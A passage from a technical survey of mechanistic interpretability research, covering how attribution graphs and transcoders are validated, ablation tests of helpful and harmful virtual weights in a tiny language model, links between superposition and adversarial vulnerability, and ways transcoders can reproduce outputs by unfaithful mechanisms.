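An attribution graph describes the transcoder's computation, with corrections for the transcoder's errors, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested such hypotheses by changing features in the original model. They replaced the MLP outputs over a range of layers with versions that had a feature weakened, strengthened or removed, then let the later layers run normally with the attention patterns fixed.

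In the most systematic test, they turned off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded the change in later features. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison used absolute values, so it didn't test whether the graphs correctly distinguish excitation from inhibition.

Part of this agreement is automatic. Turning off a feature removes its decoder vectors from the residual stream, and the graph's direct connections are calculated from those same vectors, so with attention fixed, a direct effect is almost bound to match. Indirect effects provide a real test. If the graph shows that feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A should also weaken C, but whether it does depends on what the original MLP sublayers do in between.

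A second test compared how activations in the original model and the corrected replacement responded to the same change. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the response. Although larger dictionaries gave better reconstruction, they predicted the direction of the original model's response slightly less accurately and its size much less accurately.

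The individual case studies are less strict tests of the graphs than these averages. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of related features and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. This suggests the features capture only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from those successes.

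### Adding attention

Fixing the attention patterns leaves out why the model attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. Before the softmax, which turns scores into shares of attention, a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the two residual stream vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term per pair of features:

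score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (d_i · W_QK d_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here i indexes features at the attending position, j indexes features at the position it may attend to, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices.

The method explains why Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally" in the earlier example. The relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the "Sally" position, but only in computing those heads' attention scores, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead.

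In another case, the choice of heads was more informative than the features they connected. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on "banana" feed into a judgement about the statement, but the differences between those features don't explain the answers. One set of heads carries the information when the colour fits, and another set does when it doesn't. A direct virtual weight would not capture this difference.

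The number of possible paths through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. To explain attention without this growth, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer. But these connections pass through the model's original MLP sublayers and so are no longer linear, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. Neuronpedia (2026) has since released an open tool from the OpenMOSS group that adds attention to circuit tracing.

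### Replications with open tools

Researchers have reproduced several of the prompt-level findings on open models. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a CLT with 2.5 million features on Gemma 2 2B and studied a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph contained an intermediate step for Texas. When they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to 10 times their original activation, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. They also found that reversing features for Spanish made the model continue a Spanish sentence in English. The team included two of the original researchers, so the replication is not fully independent, but others can repeat it using the same public tools.

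Goodfire trained its own CLT on GPT-2 small and reported 59% token accuracy with 79 features active per token, similar to the original results. The CLT's greater-than features differed from the neuron-level account, as described earlier. Draye and colleagues reported replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These figures are higher than those for the "telephone" prompt, but the models and prompts differ too much to compare the figures directly.

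The joint report describes graphs from several groups as generally sensible, though some parts were uninterpretable and many graphs had too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. It also gives an example in which better outputs didn't produce better graphs. Training GPT-2 transcoders to match the model's final predictions reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

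These replications support using attribution graphs on single prompts, not interpreting global weights. The joint report lists merging graphs into a more global picture as an open problem.

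## Ablation tests: which individual weights help, harm or do nothing

Joint activity can show that a connection is in use, but not whether the model would perform worse without it. Ablation tests this directly by setting one virtual weight to zero, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring whether the loss rises or falls. Researchers at Anthropic have done this in toy models whose correct weights they knew in advance, and in a language model small enough to test weights one at a time.

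### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. One compares the model with an ideal. Imagine a wide model that does the same job and has a separate, freely trained weight for every pair of features, with no narrow residual stream in between. Its weights are the ideal ones, and interference is the difference:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference

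The other definition looks only at the loss. If U_ij is the virtual weight between features i and j, then

ΔL(U_ij) = (loss with U_ij set to zero) − (loss of the intact model)

If ΔL is clearly positive, the weight is real. If removing the weight makes no difference or lowers the loss, the weight is interference.

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and compression shrinks it to 0.7. Comparison with the ideal gives an interference of −0.3, but under the ablation definition the whole weight is real, because removing it makes the model worse. The ideal weights are also hard to determine. A wide model trained freely might learn connections that have no counterpart in the small model, or its extra width might change what the features mean. Both Anthropic studies rely mainly on ablation.

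### Toy models with known weights

The simpler toy model compresses a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Earlier work used this model to study how features share dimensions. Olah and colleagues treat it as the simplest possible circuit, one that connects each feature only to itself. The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, there are 10,000 of them. Ideally, the 100 on the diagonal would be 1 and the other 9,900 would be 0.

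The two copies, trained from different random starts and deliberately stopped early, matched in their real weights but not in their spurious ones. When the researchers trained them to convergence, the real weights matched perfectly, while the spurious ones became more structured but still differed. The scatter plot of one early-stopped copy's weights against the other's looks much like one that Bricken and colleagues had made for two small language models, which is indirect evidence that those models contain interference weights too.

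In this toy model the real weights are mostly larger than the spurious ones, so a threshold on size would go a long way. Language models are less convenient. Bricken and colleagues had found a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, whose sensible and senseless weights overlapped in size. To reproduce the overlap, Olah and colleagues used a more complicated circuit:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

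Here A is a sparse random matrix, and every entry of v is −0.1. The model compresses 128 features into 16 dimensions, with separate input and output matrices. The nonzero entries of A all lie in eight blocks along its diagonal and fill about a tenth of each block, so only about 200 of the 16,384 virtual weights should differ from zero. In the trained model, however, the real and spurious weights overlap strongly in size.

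The researchers had to search for this setting. Other choices of A often led both random starts to the same solution, and even this one lost some of the desired properties when training ran to convergence. The result shows that compression can produce the overlap, but not how common the overlap is.

A variant with correlated features suggests that some of the largest spurious weights connect features that never occur together. It has two groups of 100 features, and no input contains features from both groups. The weights between the groups vary more than the weights within them, and some are very large and negative. Training puts little pressure on these weights to shrink, because no input in the data uses them.

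Measuring ΔL for every weight takes too much computation in a large model, so Olah and colleagues tested four scores that need less: the weight's size, its expected attribution, its target-weighted expected attribution, and how often it has any effect. The task was to identify the weights with a ΔL above 0.0001. The scores looked much more promising when judged by the total ΔL recovered than by the number of these weights found, presumably because the weights they miss tend to have a relatively small ΔL.

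We could solve for the ideal weights from the small model's weights, as compressed sensing does for signals, only if the small model's weights are sums of the ideal ones, and they may not be. Suppose that two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and the circuit has to double both. A single weight of 2 is enough to double both, but adding the two ideal weights would give 4.

### A language model written out as virtual weights

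Turner and colleagues, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, ran the same test on the one-layer transformer mentioned earlier. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code and fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its 1,024-neuron MLP. They then multiplied out the paths between tokens, positions, features and outputs to get the 331 million virtual weights, which fall into six families.

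| Family | What one weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | The current token or position to a possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Tokens → features | The current token or position to a transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Features → logits | A transcoder feature to a possible next token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens → attention → logits | An attended token or position to a possible next token | 83.9 million |
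| Tokens → attention → features | An attended token or position to a transcoder feature | 83.9 million |
| Query–key | Two tokens or positions, setting how strongly one attends to the other | 104.9 million |

The logits are the scores the model converts into next-token probabilities. The three attention families are large because each of the four heads has its own weights. The expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original because the transformer has no normalisation and the researchers add back the transcoder's error as a separate correction.

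One prediction shows why the weights need testing. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the token after "IN" should be "E". The direct path from the current token and position most strongly promotes "Mrs", the attention path "ely", and the MLP path "ATION". All three score "E" fairly highly, but none ranks it first. Someone reading the paths separately would find three wrong answers and couldn't tell which came from useful circuits and which from noise that does little harm.

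### Effectiveness

Turner and colleagues first ask how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. If a is the list of the weight's contributions to the logits and p is the list of next-token probabilities, then

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)] = ½ E[aᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)a]

E is the average over text. Var_p(a) is the variance of the contributions, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. The matrix in brackets is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. It uses a variance because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the predictions.

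A weight w that goes straight from a source with activation s to a single next token j has a simpler formula:

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

The factor p_j(1 − p_j) is close to zero when the token is implausible. If the source's activation is 1, a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00005. A weight of 0.3 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.0072, 144 times as high.

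For weights into transcoder features, the calculation starts with the change in the feature's activation f:

Δf = f − JumpReLU(f_pre − s·w)

Here f_pre is the feature's input before the threshold. This formula accounts for the inhibition that TWERA misses. Suppose a source with an activation of 5 and a weight of −0.8 lowers a feature's input to −1. Without the weight, the input would be 3, and if that exceeds the threshold, Δf is −3. The query–key weights need rougher approximations, such as assuming that a shift in attention doesn't turn features on or off.

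### Helpfulness

Helpfulness is the average of ΔL over text, so it is positive when the model does worse without the weight. An exact formula exists for weights that go straight to the logits. If t is the correct next token, then

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + s·w·1(j = t)]

The term 1(j = t) is 1 when the promoted token j is the correct token t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that s·w is 2 and that this raises the probability of j from 0.14% to 1%. Removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.009 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) when another token is correct, and raises it by about 1.99 nats when j is correct. The weight therefore helps on average if j is correct more than about 0.43% of the time. If j is correct 0.3% of the time, the weight counts as harmful because it raises the probability too far, although a smaller increase would have helped.

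For the other families, the researchers have to rerun the model without the weight. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell even whether a weight helps or hurts on average. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for each weight in their random samples.

The two measures are closely related. If the model's probabilities were correct in every context, removing a weight would raise the average loss by exactly the KL divergence that effectiveness estimates, so no weight could be harmful.

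### Four units examined closely

The largest weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which is never the correct next token in training. The second term of the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero, and the weight can only do harm. It has very little effect, because other paths push "utions" down, and is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible upper-case continuations.

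This is the study's clearest evidence of interference. The weight connects two vocabulary tokens and doesn't involve the transcoder, so a badly learned feature can't explain the result.

Large weights can also make sense. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the full stop used in East Asian writing and the opening bytes of Chinese characters. These weights are quite helpful, and the strongest negative ones suppress tokens that would be out of place, such as "European". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

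A feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, gives less clear results. Its largest raw weights go to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but the feature's most harmful weights stay mixed in with helpful ones near the top.

The measures add information beyond weight size for the newline feature described earlier, which depends mostly on inhibition. Its most effective and helpful weights are the negative ones from other whitespace tokens and the small one from the newline itself, rather than the position weights that look largest. This ranking led the researchers to their explanation of the feature, but they had to work out the role of attention separately.

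### How common helpful and harmful weights are

The median weight from "IN" to the output tokens is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness is about a ten-thousandth of the largest. Effectiveness values span ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between effective and ineffective weights, so any cutoff is arbitrary.

Turner and colleagues then sampled 1,111 weights from all six families, with extra coverage of the extremes. The ineffective weights had almost no helpful or harmful effect, the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. There was no such consistent gap in raw size. This result is less surprising because effectiveness and helpfulness are linked. A weight with a large effect can be harmful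 only if the predictions it changes are badly wrong.

In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, about 40% had negative mean helpfulness, and 12.7% had no effect. Helpful weights were only slightly more common than harmful ones, but their total effect on the loss was about 13 times as large.

The 47.6% figure doesn't estimate how many weights belong to meaningful circuits. Under the helpfulness formula, a negative weight to a token that never comes next is always helpful, even if it is negative only because of how the vectors happen to overlap. A spurious weight therefore counts as helpful or harmful depending on which sign it happens to have. Excluding weights whose confidence interval includes zero still leaves tens of percent, but with a billion tokens per weight, even a negligible effect can have an interval that excludes zero.

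### Pruning

If most virtual weights do nothing, removing them should leave a sparser model that a person could read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order from least to most effective and measured the loss on held-out text.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.01 nats means the probability of the correct token falls by about 1% on average, so removing 70% of the weights does little harm. Removing weights by size does far more harm at every level of pruning. However, the 99 million remaining weights are 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers pruned to about the original model's parameter count, performance became much worse.

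Helpfulness might be a better filter because it separates good effects from bad ones. Among the sampled weights, the most helpful 2.43% accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. In the full model, 2.43% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters.

Turner and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the basis, the set of units that the weights connect. Pruning by effectiveness already reduces the model to roughly the density at which nearly all the helpfulness survives, so they suspect that no other score would do much better. But the same computation can be dense in one basis and sparse in another. Suppose that each of 1,000 tokens that end a word promotes each of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Connecting the tokens directly takes a million weights, all of them helpful. Adding one unit for "a word has just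 ended" reduces this to 2,000. Filtering can't produce this shorter description because it only deletes weights and can't add the missing unit.

The argument is persuasive for a rule like this one, but the 90% figure leaves more room for a better filter than their conclusion suggests. If the sample is representative and the effects simply add up, the helpful weights lower the loss by about 6.1 nats in total and the harmful ones raise it by about 0.5. Giving up a tenth of the benefit would raise the loss by 0.6 nats, and removing the harmful weights might offset most of that. This estimate is very rough, because the 2.43% comes to only about 190 sampled weights and the effects evidently don't simply add up. The net total of 5.6 nats is more than the 4.94 nats by which the whole model beats uniform guessing.

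Researchers disagree about where to look for a better basis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that a model's own neurons are more readable than their reputation suggests, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, doubts that superposition is why neurons looked uninterpretable. The weight from "IN" to "utions" would remain under either view, since it passes through the 256 dimensions of the residual stream without touching the MLP.

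### How far the results carry over

The study used a one-layer transformer, which has no weights from one transcoder feature to another. This is the largest difference between the study and the use of transcoders in ordinary language models. The closest equivalents are the weights from tokens to features and from features to logits. Weights into features were generally less effective and less helpful than weights into logits, but they showed the same patterns. It is reasonable to expect interference between features in different layers too, though the percentages could be quite different.

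Most models also use normalisation, so the connection between two features has no single fixed weight to remove. The small model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so further training might remove some harmful weights, or it might fit more circuits into the same space and create new harmful weights. In the toy model, further training changed the structure of the interference without eliminating it.

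Some apparent interference may come from the transcoder, because several of its features each respond to unrelated things. A weight that looks senseless for one meaning of such a feature may be useful for another. The correction for the transcoder's error also stays in place during pruning, so some of the pruned model's accuracy comes from a part that no virtual weight describes.

Removing one weight at a time can make a weight look less useful or more useful than it is. If two sources can each activate a feature without the other, removing either one changes little, so both look useless. A weight can look too useful when two inputs cancel, as the direct and attention-based position inputs to the newline feature nearly do. Across 271 contexts, each unit of one was accompanied by −0.993 units of the other. Removing a direct position weight would leave nothing to cancel the matching attention-based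 input, which could hurt the predictions. The weight would then count as helpful even though the two inputs together contribute almost nothing.

The measurements also don't scale. A transcoder with 10 million features has about 100 trillion feature pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that researchers may need billions of features. For large models, the practical choice is still a proxy such as TWERA. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), TWERA modestly improved predictions of which features steer a model's answers. Turner and colleagues found that a related measure of expected attribution agreed closely with effectiveness in their small model. This supports using such proxies to find influential weights, but not to tell helpful weights from harmful ones. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted substantially from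 fully decomposing models towards nearer-term safety work.

### Whether safety research can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues think alignment research can quite likely focus on real weights, or at least that interference matters much less, though they are not fully convinced. They suggest that analyzing a model's mechanisms globally may be possible only if this is true. The argument for this view is that interference is a by-product of compression. If a model learned a harmful strategy because it improved performance in training, an ablation test should show that the weights behind it are helpful, provided the test uses the same training objective.

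Adversarial examples are the main reason for doubt, since an attacker can choose an input on which spurious weights take effect, even if they normally do nothing. Pruning 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by 0.011 nats on ordinary held-out text, but this doesn't show whether the pruned model would respond to an attack as the original does.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in the same kind of toy model, again with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They varied how often features occurred, which changed how many the model packed into each dimension. More packing generally made the model easier to attack. Training on attacked inputs, in turn, reduced the packing, and models without such training had about twice as much interference between features.

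Gorton and Lewis have weaker evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier. SAEs reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also activated more SAE features than clean images, with averages of 351 and 126 in the last stage. But nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real model, so they could not test whether it makes ResNet18 vulnerable to attack.

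Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, connect attacks to virtual weights more directly. Their simplest network compresses the evidence for k classes into fewer than k dimensions with a matrix W_e, then reads out each class c with a vector w_c. The small change to the input that does most to turn class j into class k is proportional to

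W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Each entry is the difference between two virtual weights, one from that input to class k and one from the same input to class j. The best attack therefore also changes inputs that are evidence for unrelated classes, even though their weights to j and k would ideally be zero. Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. Much of that agreement is automatic, because in a linear network the search follows a gradient built from the same weights. Attacks on image classifiers with an artificial bottleneck also had the predicted structure, which is more informative. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable, but that models can be vulnerable without it.

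They also found that the share of attacks that worked on a second model rose from 5% to 98% as the two models' feature directions became more alike. This seems to conflict with the toy models of Olah and colleagues, where interference was unrelated from one model to another. The difference is probably due to the data. The toy models' features were independent, so nothing favoured one arrangement over another, but correlations in real data push separately trained models towards similar arrangements. Gong et al. (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, likewise found that interference patterns shared by two small language models could be used to change the behaviour of much larger ones.

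## When a transcoder computes the right output by a different mechanism

A weight between two transcoder features can pass an ablation test even if the original MLP has no matching connection. To learn about the MLP from the weight, we also need the transcoder to be mechanistically faithful, meaning that it reaches its outputs by the same steps as the MLP. In some small networks that researchers built with known mechanisms, a transcoder gives the right outputs by the wrong steps.

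### Representation and computation

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms put a list in order, so you can't tell from a sorted list which one produced it. He argues that the problem became much more serious when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders in 2024, and says he underappreciated this at the time.

An SAE models a representation. If its features reconstruct a vector and each has a clear meaning, they validly describe what the vector contains, even if they are awkward for explaining the next computation. A transcoder models a computation, so it also implies how one vector produces another. It can have interpretable features and low error on ordinary text while following a different rule from the MLP, and the two rules may then give different outputs on unusual text.

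A per-layer transcoder can diverge only so far from the MLP's mechanism, because it has a single layer of nonlinear units and must match the model's real output after one MLP sublayer. Similarly, a sorting program that had to match another program's memory after every step would have little freedom to use a different algorithm.

Korznikov and colleagues think the transcoder's training target is an advantage. The transcoder beat the SAE on their sparse children's-story model, and they suggest this is because an SAE can reach a low error with features that are only geometrically convenient, while a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour across all its inputs, which rules out many such solutions. This is compatible with Olah's concern, since a transcoder may be more tightly constrained than an SAE and still have more ways to be wrong.

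### A feature for a repeated input

Olah's toy network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

If x_i is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. In the basic version of the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. Olah trained a transcoder on this network, and it learned the original neurons almost exactly. Training on outputs alone can therefore find the right mechanism.

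He then changed the data and left the network as it was. In 5% of the examples, the input was now the same point:

p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …]

The transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

Olah calls it a datapoint feature, because it is active on p and writes p. Such a feature would be correct if the network had memorised p. But this network treats every number separately and has no special response to p, so the transcoder has memorised p even though the network hasn't.

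The sparsity penalty favors the datapoint feature because the correct solution needs three active features on p, while the datapoint feature can handle p alone. If λ is 1 and b is 2, the feature's input on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it correctly writes (1, 1, 1) in the first three positions. On most other inputs, the first three numbers add up to less than 2, so the feature stays off.

To save anything, the transcoder must also keep the three ordinary features off on p, and Olah found that they had rotated to do this. For example, the first might compute x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃. This gives −0.2 on p, so the feature is off. It still gives x₁ when the other two numbers are zero, but the rotated features make errors on rarer inputs. If the first three numbers are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the three features would return 0.44, 0.12 and 0 instead of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.

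To detect datapoint features automatically, Olah scores each feature f by its contribution y_f(p) to the output on p:

memorisation = max(0, y_f(p) · p̂ − max_j y_f(p) · u_j)

Here p̂ is p scaled to length 1, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the directions of the three separate numbers. A feature that writes (1, 1, 1) scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. A feature that writes (1, 0, 0) scores zero, because 0.58 − 1 is negative.

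A transcoder can memorise a point that the network hasn't only if the point is repeated in the transcoder's training data and training favours sparse activations. When Olah varied the number of repetitions and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product, so more repetition could make up for a weaker penalty.

Both conditions are common in practice. Transcoders for language models are trained with a sparsity penalty or a fixed number of active features, and web text is full of repeated licences and boilerplate. However, a language model may well have memorised the same passages, and a transcoder feature for one of them would then be faithful. The text that activates the feature would look the same either way, so it can't show whether the feature is faithful.

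### Matching the Jacobian

The transcoder and the network agree on p itself but respond differently to small changes around it. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the network raises only y₁. The datapoint feature raises y₁, y₂ and y₃ together. The Jacobian, the matrix of these responses, shows the difference. For the first three numbers it is

| | Response to x₁ | Response to x₂ | Response to x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
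| y₁ in the network | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ in the network | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y₃ in the network | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y₁, y₂ or y₃ in the transcoder | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty for this difference to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the penalty on p is 6 in this example. Computing full Jacobians for a language model would take far too much compute, but the penalty can be estimated with much less. Up to a constant, it equals the average of ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖² over random vectors v, and backpropagation can compute J_MLP v and J_TC v without forming either matrix.

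The Jacobian is sensible to compare because it combines the weights in a form that doesn't change when the units are reordered, or when an input vector is doubled and the matching output vector is halved. For a ReLU layer, it is the sum over the active units of the outer product of each unit's output and input vectors. It also depends on which units are active together on a given input, which the weights alone don't show.

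In the toy problem, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature. The features for the three separate numbers stayed slightly rotated, so the mechanism was close to the original but not identical.

A transcoder could in principle satisfy the new penalty without becoming more faithful. For example, two features can depend on the same quantity u, with one computing ReLU(u) and the other ReLU(10u − 9.9). At u = 1, the second has a tenth of the activation and ten times the slope. If the sparsity penalty grows with activation, the transcoder can adjust its Jacobian with little added sparsity penalty by using features with large weights and very negative biases. A similar problem, known as gradient masking, has occurred in image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. Olah's sparsity penalty levels off for large activations, so it is closer to counting active features and gives less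 advantage to features with small activations and steep slopes. He also suggests penalizing the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

A perfect match may not be desirable. Suppose the MLP spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When only this feature is present, all ten neurons are on, and the Jacobian combines one strong response for the feature with up to nine weaker ones for the neurons' other roles. Olah regards the weaker responses as an artefact of superposition. A transcoder that copied them would reproduce the interference it is supposed to remove.

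Sparse transcoders are far from a perfect match, partly because of their low rank. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of only about 0.3 for one Gemma transcoder. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that the match seemed to get worse as transcoders grew.

Olah asks readers to treat the results like preliminary ones shared at a lab meeting. They show that a transcoder can learn a mechanism the original network doesn't use, even when it replaces only one layer. Because they come from a toy network, they don't show how often this happens in a language model.

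He also distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity. For example, if the lookup-table features for addition split up a smooth structure, they make the computation harder to understand but don't necessarily misdescribe it, and their virtual weights are still informative.

### Two steps collapsed into one

Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained to stay close to the original model than per-layer transcoders are, because a feature can write to layers long after the one it reads. In the sorting comparison, this is like requiring the second program to have the right memory contents after each step, but letting it compute all the later states at the start.

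Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested whether CLTs take advantage of this. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

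If a is 1 and b is −1, e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Its output is 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so superposition doesn't complicate the result. The second layer depends on the first because it reads only e, f, g and h.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four correspond to the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and they write both the intermediate values and the final answer. Each of the other four detects that one of the XORs is false. Their negative contributions to the final answer cancel the positive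 ones wherever the answer should be false.

The CLT is a lookup table from inputs to answers. Its weights represent the network as computing the final answer directly from a, b, c and d, alongside the XORs. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network got the structure right, with second-layer features that took input only from the four intermediate values and were active only when the expression was true.

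The CLT has about two active features per input on average, whereas the original network has only 1.25 active neurons, so the CLT's solution isn't especially sparse. The number of active features therefore doesn't by itself explain why training produced a shortcut.

### Why extra decoders cost little

Lange and colleagues trace the bias towards shortcuts to the way training charges for decoders. In a TopK CLT, the only limit is on the number of active features, so an active feature can write to any number of later layers for free. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that does depend on the decoders. For one feature it is

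λ tanh(c × ‖W_dec‖ × a)

where a is the feature's activation, λ and c are constants, and W_dec is all of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. The length of the joined vector grows slowly. With N decoder vectors of length 1, it is √N, so writing to nine layers triples the length instead of multiplying it by nine.

The tanh function further reduces the penalty for extra decoders because it levels off near 1. Suppose a feature writes to one layer and the CLT must also produce an output at a later layer. The CLT can either give that feature a second decoder of equal length or activate a separate feature at the later layer with the same activation. The table shows how much each option adds to the penalty, leaving out λ. The first column is the value inside the tanh before the change. The last column uses Lange and colleagues' proposed modification of the penalty, which adds up the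 decoders' lengths separately.

| Value inside the tanh | Separate feature | Second decoder | Second decoder, lengths added separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.078 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.029 | 0.035 |

The second decoder adds 40% as much penalty as a separate feature would when the feature is weakly active, and 3% as much when it is strongly active. The modified penalty makes the two options nearly equal for weakly active features and changes almost nothing for strongly active ones.

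This may be why the proposal did little in practice. Hansen tried it while training CLTs for Qwen3 models and saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. The lengths of the decoder vectors also varied more, which made c harder to set.

A shortcut may need many features, since a shallow network often needs far more units than a deep one to compute the same function. But the sparsity penalty applies only to active features, so a lookup table with a million entries incurs little penalty if each input activates one or two of them. The size of the dictionary is still a limit, and it may matter more for language, where there are far too many combinations to list, than for a problem with 16 inputs.

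Lange and colleagues also suggest restricting each feature's output to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400 and prevent the longest shortcuts, though a feature could still skip steps within its range. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* develops a different approach, in which each feature depends on only a few earlier ones.

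### Signs of shortcuts in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so evidence from language models is indirect. Lange and colleagues first trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using about 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of web text. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had a similar number at every layer. The researchers trained all the per-layer transcoders together with a summed loss, so joint training can't explain the difference.

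Next they compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using a public CLT by Hanna and Piotrowski and the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. For each layer n, they calculated the share of positive attribution that comes from features in layers 0 to n:

share(n) = (sum of positive edges from layers 0 to n) / (sum of all positive edges)

With per-layer transcoders, the share rose roughly in a straight line, whereas with the CLT nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. The number of prompts is uncertain, because the researchers give it as 60 in their description of the method and 45 in the graph's caption. Either number is consistent with their statement that they split the prompts equally between memorised passages, hand-written prompts and random sentences from the internet.

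The shortcut hypothesis predicts both results, but a faithful CLT might produce them too, because merging repeated features also moves activity and attribution towards the first layers. The Gemma comparison uses dictionaries from two groups, so some of the gap may come from differences in training.

Merging is harmless when several layers add to the same feature independently, as if they were one wide MLP, but it is a mistake when a later layer depends on the result of an earlier one. To distinguish the two cases, Lange and colleagues propose blocking what the earlier layer passes to the later one. The behaviour should survive if the layers work independently, but it does not survive in the XOR network.

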